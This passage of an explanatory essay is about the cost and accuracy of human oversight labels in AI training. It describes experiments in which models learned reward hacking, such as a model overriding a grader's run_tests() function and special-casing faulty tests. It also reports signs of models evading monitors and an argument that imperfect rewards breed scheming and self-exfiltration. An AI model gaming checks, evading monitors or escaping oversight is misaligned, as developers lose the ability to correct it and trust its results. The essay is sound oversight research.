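Judging every step can cost almost as much as judging the finished work. If a research project has 50 important decisions and an expert needs 15 minutes for each, the supervision costs $1,875 per attempt, compared with an estimated $2,400 for reviewing a finished paper. But the agent can use the judgements while it is still working. In Kirgis and colleagues' personality study, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An hour with an expert at that point would have cost $150 and might have redirected the remaining five days of work.

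## Few expensive labels or many cheap ones

A training run can contain millions of attempts, too many for an expert to spend an hour on each. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that this is the usual difficulty in overseeing AI. People could work out whether almost any single action was good if they investigated it for long enough, but they can't afford to do that for every action. A company therefore has to decide how much to spend reviewing each action, and that amount limits how subtle a fault its reviewers can catch.

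Suppose a company has $1 million to check a million attempts. It could spend $1 on each, which pays for 24 seconds of a reviewer's time at $150 an hour. Or it could buy 6,667 one-hour audits and rely on the training grader for the other 99.3% of attempts.

Shlegeris distinguishes how many labels a company can produce in a given time (throughput) from how long each label takes (latency). Hiring a hundred more engineers would produce more audits a week but would not shorten a two-day audit, and an agent that needs approval for a risky action has to wait for the audit to finish.

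The best balance may also shift as models improve. If larger models learn more from each reward, companies may do best to buy far fewer labels than they do today and spend much more on each.

### What a fixed budget should buy

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured this trade-off on yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer to a question about a short text is right. They priced a correct label at $1 and a weak label at $0.10. The weak labels came from a small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, that they had trained on the task. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on weak labels and then on a separate set of correct ones, varying how they divided the budget between the two.

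The prices are notional, because Mallen and Belrose are interested in work where a label costs far more. The second column of the table restates each budget at $150 per correct label and $15 per weak one. The accuracies are averages over three tasks on which guessing scores 50%.

| Budget at $1 per correct label | Budget at $150 per correct label | Best accuracy | Share of labels that should be weak |
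|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | $2,550 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | $9,750 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | $38,550 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | $153,750 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | $614,550 | 87% | None |

With $65, a developer gets better results from 650 weak labels than from 65 correct ones. With $257, the best mixture is roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, which splits the money about evenly. The model learns what the task is from the weak labels, but after enough of them, more add little, and the money is better spent on correct labels. With $4,097, the developer can afford enough correct labels to do without weak ones.

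Two cheap additions helped a little. Putting two worked examples in front of each question raised accuracy by up to 5 points, and it barely mattered whether the labels on those examples were right. Using the correct labels for the questions where the model was least sure raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at the $257 budget but made no difference at larger budgets. That two-point gain is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, and training has to pause while somebody labels the chosen questions.

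Larger models needed fewer correct labels, as Shlegeris had suggested. On a broad set of exam questions, 256 to 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's ability, but they brought out most of the 70B version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten labels, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepts. Ten audits at $150 each cost $1,500. Size may not be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's earlier training could have made such questions easy for GPT-4o-mini.

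These results probably overstate how useful expensive labels would be for training agents. The models already knew many of the answers, and a few labels were enough to get them to give those answers. An agent that has to learn something new can't rely on existing knowledge in this way, and Mallen and Belrose expect additional difficulties in reinforcement learning, where an agent may rarely make a good attempt to learn from. They also could not study accuracies above 99%, about the level needed to find rare false passes, because their benchmarks contain too many errors.

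Weak labels are also more dangerous in reinforcement learning, because an agent can learn to produce more of the attempts that a weak label overrates. In the experiment, the small model made its mistakes on a fixed set of questions.

### Rewarding only some attempts

Developers can also give the expensive label to only a fraction of the attempts. In 2016 Paul Christiano called this *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent receives a reward on only some attempts, but its developers care about how well it does on all of them. They can train a model to predict the expensive label and use its predictions as rewards for the other attempts, which makes better use of the data than ignoring those attempts.

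*Active Reinforcement Learning*, by Krueger and colleagues, appeared the same year and lets the agent choose when to pay a fixed cost to see its reward. The agent has to weigh that cost against what it would learn. Even when the task is just choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts, the exact value of this information is too hard to compute, so the researchers used rules of thumb. A company checking for false passes would want to choose the audits itself, because an agent that chose them could learn to steer auditors away from its weakest work.

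### A small audit can correct the average

Developers can learn from even a small random audit how far to trust a cheap grader overall. In a method called *prediction-powered inference*, they take the grader's average over all attempts and add the average difference between the auditors' verdicts and the grader's on the audited attempts.

Suppose a grader passes 70% of 10,000 attempts. Auditors check 200 attempts at random, and their pass rate on those 200 is 24 percentage points below the grader's, about the gap METR found between tests and maintainers. The corrected estimate is 70 − 24 = 46%. If all the disagreements are false passes, its standard error is

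√(0.24 × 0.76 / 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 10,000) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3 points. The true rate is therefore probably between 40% and 52%. At $150 an audit, this costs $30,000.

The 10,000 automatic scores add little here. The 200 audits alone would give a standard error of 3.5 points, so the scores are worth about 66 extra audits. The correction saves the most money when the grader is already good. If the grader wrongly passed only 2% of attempts, the standard error would fall to about 1.1 points, which would take roughly 1,800 audits to match without the grader.

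It does not correct individual rewards. In the example, about 2,400 of the 7,000 passing attempts are false passes, and the auditors have identified about 48 of them. The other 2,350 or so still earn full reward. Subtracting 0.24 from every reward would not affect training, because the algorithm compares attempts with one another and the differences between their rewards would stay the same.

Developers could instead make each reward correct on average. Let *g* be the grader's score, *y* the auditor's and *p* the share of attempts that auditors check. An unaudited attempt earns *g*, and an audited one earns

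*g* + (*y* − *g*)/*p*.

With *p* = 0.02, a false pass receives a reward of 1 if nobody audits it and 1 − 50 = −49 if somebody does. Its average reward is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−49) = 0, which is correct. But training would depend heavily on which 48 false passes the auditors happened to pick, and one mistaken audit would do as much damage as 50 ordinary grading errors.

A less drastic option is to correct each type of attempt separately, for instance by lowering the reward for patches that touch the test files. This correction requires enough audits of each type. If developers divide 200 audits among ten types, the standard error for each type is almost 10 points.

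### A cheap substitute for an expensive judge

*Features as Rewards* used predictions of an expensive label to train Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, to make fewer false claims in long answers. The label was a Gemini verdict based on web searches. The researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict these verdicts. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims in Gemma's answers, and another scored Gemma's attempts to retract or correct them. Using the probes cut the estimated cost of the rewards for 300 training steps from $344,000 to $3,800.

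The $344,000 is probably too low, because it covers only search fees and assumes that training never discards an attempt it has scored. The $3,800 covers renting 128 processors at $2.40 an hour each for the time they spent computing rewards, but not the Gemini verdicts used to train the probes. There were about 176,000 of these verdicts, judging from a side experiment that trained a model directly on the same examples. At 3.5 cents each, they would add about $6,200, bringing the total to about $10,000. That is still only 3% of the judge's price, because training scores 9.8 million examples and Gemini labels fewer than 2% as many.

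The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but training the model accounted for only 10 of those points. Inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing made the rest of the answer more careful, which accounted for another 35, and the corrections themselves accounted for 13. The side experiment is better evidence for using a few expensive labels to build a reward. Training Gemma to imitate the labelled examples reduced false claims by 39%, and using the same labels to train the scoring probes reduced them by over 15 points more. However, the researchers evaluated only one imitation run.

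The agent may find attempts that the substitute overrates. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* points out that this can happen even if the expensive label is perfect, because a learned imitation will be wrong on attempts unlike those it learned from. *Features as Rewards* reduces the risk by running the scoring probes on a frozen copy of Gemma, so training can't alter the activity they read. The agent apparently found it easier to correct its claims than to fool the probes, though the researchers accept that longer training might change that. They also measured the improvement with the same Gemini procedure that had labelled the examples, so only their hand-checks could reveal a mistake that Gemini made both times.

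### How accurate the labels have to be

An experiment from December 2025 tested imperfect labels against a known form of reward hacking. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems and left a loophole in the grader. The grader checked each solution with a function called `run_tests()`, but a solution could define its own function of that name, which replaced the real one. Before training, the model did this in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. It found the loophole within about 100 training steps, and by the end of training it used the loophole in 79% of attempts on new problems.

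The researchers then repeated the training with various monitors that flagged hacks, and either penalised the flagged attempts or discarded them. With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced hacking to about zero and discarding reduced it to 0.9%. With a monitor whose labels they flipped at random 10% of the time, penalties left hacking at an average of 15%, because it took over in one of the three runs.

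The reward values explain that run. A solution earned 3 points for passing and 0.5 for correct formatting, and the penalty for a flagged hack was 3 points. A flagged hack therefore earned 0.5, the same as an honest failure, while a hack that escaped detection earned 3.5. If one in ten hacks escapes, hacking earns an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. The penalty removes the incentive to hack only if it exceeds 3 divided by the share of hacks caught, which is 3.33 points here. If developers relied on random audits of 2% of attempts, the penalty would have to exceed 150 points.

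A probe that was right only 80% of the time in training eliminated hacking when the researchers used it for penalties. It did better than the monitor that was right 90% of the time, so accuracy alone did not determine the outcome. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap language-model judge, was right only about half the time but caught 85–95% of the hacks. Penalizing the attempts it flagged also gave some protection, but this penalized many honest solutions too, and the model being trained learned less programming. Discarding the attempts that Haiku flagged failed to prevent hacking in two of three runs.

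For a developer who mainly wants to stop a known hack, catching most cases therefore matters more than labeling them with few errors, although false alarms make the model less capable. A run with the probe cost about $60 in computing, while auditing all 51,200 attempts by hand would have cost $768,000 even at $15 each. But the researchers knew the loophole in advance and could train the probe on examples of it.

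The model also showed signs of learning to evade the monitors. In the runs where hacking took over, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and the end of training. In one of these runs, the model's answers grew unusually long, and Haiku was worse at judging long answers. With so few runs, this could be a coincidence.

### Perfect labels can still teach hacking

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested whether correct labels are enough in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. Each programming problem came with a few tests, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails that test, so a program can pass all the tests only by including a special case for the wrong one. Every problem therefore separates solving the task from passing the tests, as a decorrelated episode does.

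Azarbal and colleagues first instructed GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its program, and it wrote special cases in 28% of its answers. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining special cases with a language-model judge and then by hand. The hand-check found two or three that the judge had missed, which left 146 honest examples. They then deleted the instruction and trained the model on these examples.

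After training, the model special-cased its programs significantly more often on new problems of the same kind, even though none of the programs it had learned from were special-cased. The rate fell when the researchers left the instruction in the training examples.

The likely cause is the reasoning written before each program. Half of the examples mention the tests, and 32% include a stated intention to pass them. In one, the task is to return the smallest of three numbers. The reasoning mentions that a test expects the wrong answer and raises the option of adding a condition to get around this, but the final program is correct. The example passes if its label depends only on the program, and training then reinforces the reasoning along with the answer.

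The same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. But in every model, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it.

Azarbal and colleagues say this is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. Companies don't normally tell a model to cheat and then delete the instruction. The experiment also trained the model to imitate selected answers instead of using reinforcement learning, and it did not include a model trained on the programs without the reasoning, which would have tested the explanation directly. But the Qwen experiment produced a milder version of the same result. When its researchers discarded every successful hack, the model increasingly wrote correct solutions that also tried to replace `run_tests()`. Training reinforced this habit even though the labels were perfect, because the habit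 accompanied correct solutions.

This fits the view in Turner's earlier essay that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. It also suggests labeling the reasoning as well as the result. Researchers are wary of that because a model punished for suspicious reasoning may learn to stop writing it down.

### The regress of graders

Suppose developers train a coding agent on tests and penalise it whenever an audit finds a false pass. The penalties rule out "make the tests pass" as an account of what earns reward, but "make the tests pass and satisfy any auditor" still fits every reward the agent has received. If the developers add a stricter auditor, "satisfy the strictest auditor" fits. So adding more labels to training never leaves "fix the bug" as the only aim that fits the rewards.

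If the strictest check makes mistakes, the rewards favour satisfying the checks over fixing bugs. Suppose the agent produces 1,000 false passes and the auditors catch 950. The other 50 earn full reward, as an agent that aims to satisfy the checks would expect, even though the bugs aren't fixed.

Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on what the agent visibly does and on the results, as almost all rewards in current use do. Under such a reward, punishing an agent for lying is the same as punishing it for getting caught. Because no check is perfect, Byrnes argues, a capable agent will come to want to break the rules whenever it can get away with it, and would copy itself out of the laboratory if it were sure that nobody would notice. He is mainly concerned with future systems that learn as the human brain does.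 He thinks the argument would also apply to language models if their abilities came mostly from reinforcement learning, which he did not believe was true in 2025.

The regress shows that the rewards are compatible with a bad aim, but it doesn't show that training produces one. What an agent learns also depends on what it could do before training and on how it reached its answers, as the perfect-label experiment shows. These factors can help or hinder the developers.

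**Unpredictable audits.** An agent that can't tell which attempts auditors will check has a reason to do all of them properly. The Qwen experiment partly supports this, because penalties often prevented hacking even though the monitors missed some cases. Byrnes accepts that traps and surprise checks may control an agent's behaviour but denies that they change what it wants. He thinks the agent would just get better at recognising traps. He compares it to a prisoner who has been caught escaping several times but will still leave if a riot kills the guards and the gate is open. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the prisoner wanted to leave before anybody punished him, while punishment during training helps to form the agent's aims. Neither side has tested this on agents capable enough to settle the question.

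"Follow the rules" is a simpler aim than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", so a model might learn it first. Mallen and Belrose cite encouraging evidence from a 2023 study by Burns and colleagues, in which large models trained on flawed labels often gave more accurate answers than the labels themselves. Byrnes replies that reinforcement learning already teaches programs to make exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. He thinks simplicity could decide between aims that earn equal reward, but the rewards are no longer equal once the agent has earned some for rule-breaking that nobody caught. The simpler aim may also be the wrong one, since replacing the test function was much easier for Qwen than solving a hard programming problem.

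Christiano has argued for training an agent only on rewards from graders that improve along with it, for instance because AI assistants help check its work. Byrnes objects that the assistants will still miss things. A commenter on his essay replies that they only need to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. The commenter adds that training reinforces a devious plan only if the plan brings a benefit within the period the reward covers. That period is short for most current tasks, but it grows with task length, so an agent rewarded for the result of a month's work could benefit from a plan that takes weeks.

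Byrnes thinks some rewards that depend on the inside of a model could avoid the problem. The regress still applies to the probes that score corrections in *Features as Rewards*, because they read the activity of a frozen copy of the model as it processes the agent's text. Their scores therefore depend only on what the agent wrote. If developers used the agent's own activity instead, training could teach the agent to produce the activity that the probes reward.

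Developers can keep a stronger label out of training and use it only to test the finished agent. Hidden tests in SpecBench exposed a supposed compiler that only looked up stored answers, and the hidden benchmark in Chen and colleagues' study confirmed that the agents' improvements were real. Testing takes far fewer labels than training. If 2% of an agent's accepted attempts are false passes, 149 random audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one, at a cost of about $22,000. If the rate is 0.2%, the same chance requires about 1,500 audits, which cost about $225,000.

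Developers who retrain after every failed test, and release the first agent that passes, are selecting for agents that satisfy the test. The pressure is much weaker than in training, since they choose among a few agents instead of rewarding millions of attempts. How much it matters depends on how often training produces a sound agent. Suppose the test catches 90% of unsound agents and passes every sound one. If half of all training runs produce a sound agent, 9% of the agents that pass will be unsound. If only one run in a hundred does, 91% will be unsound.
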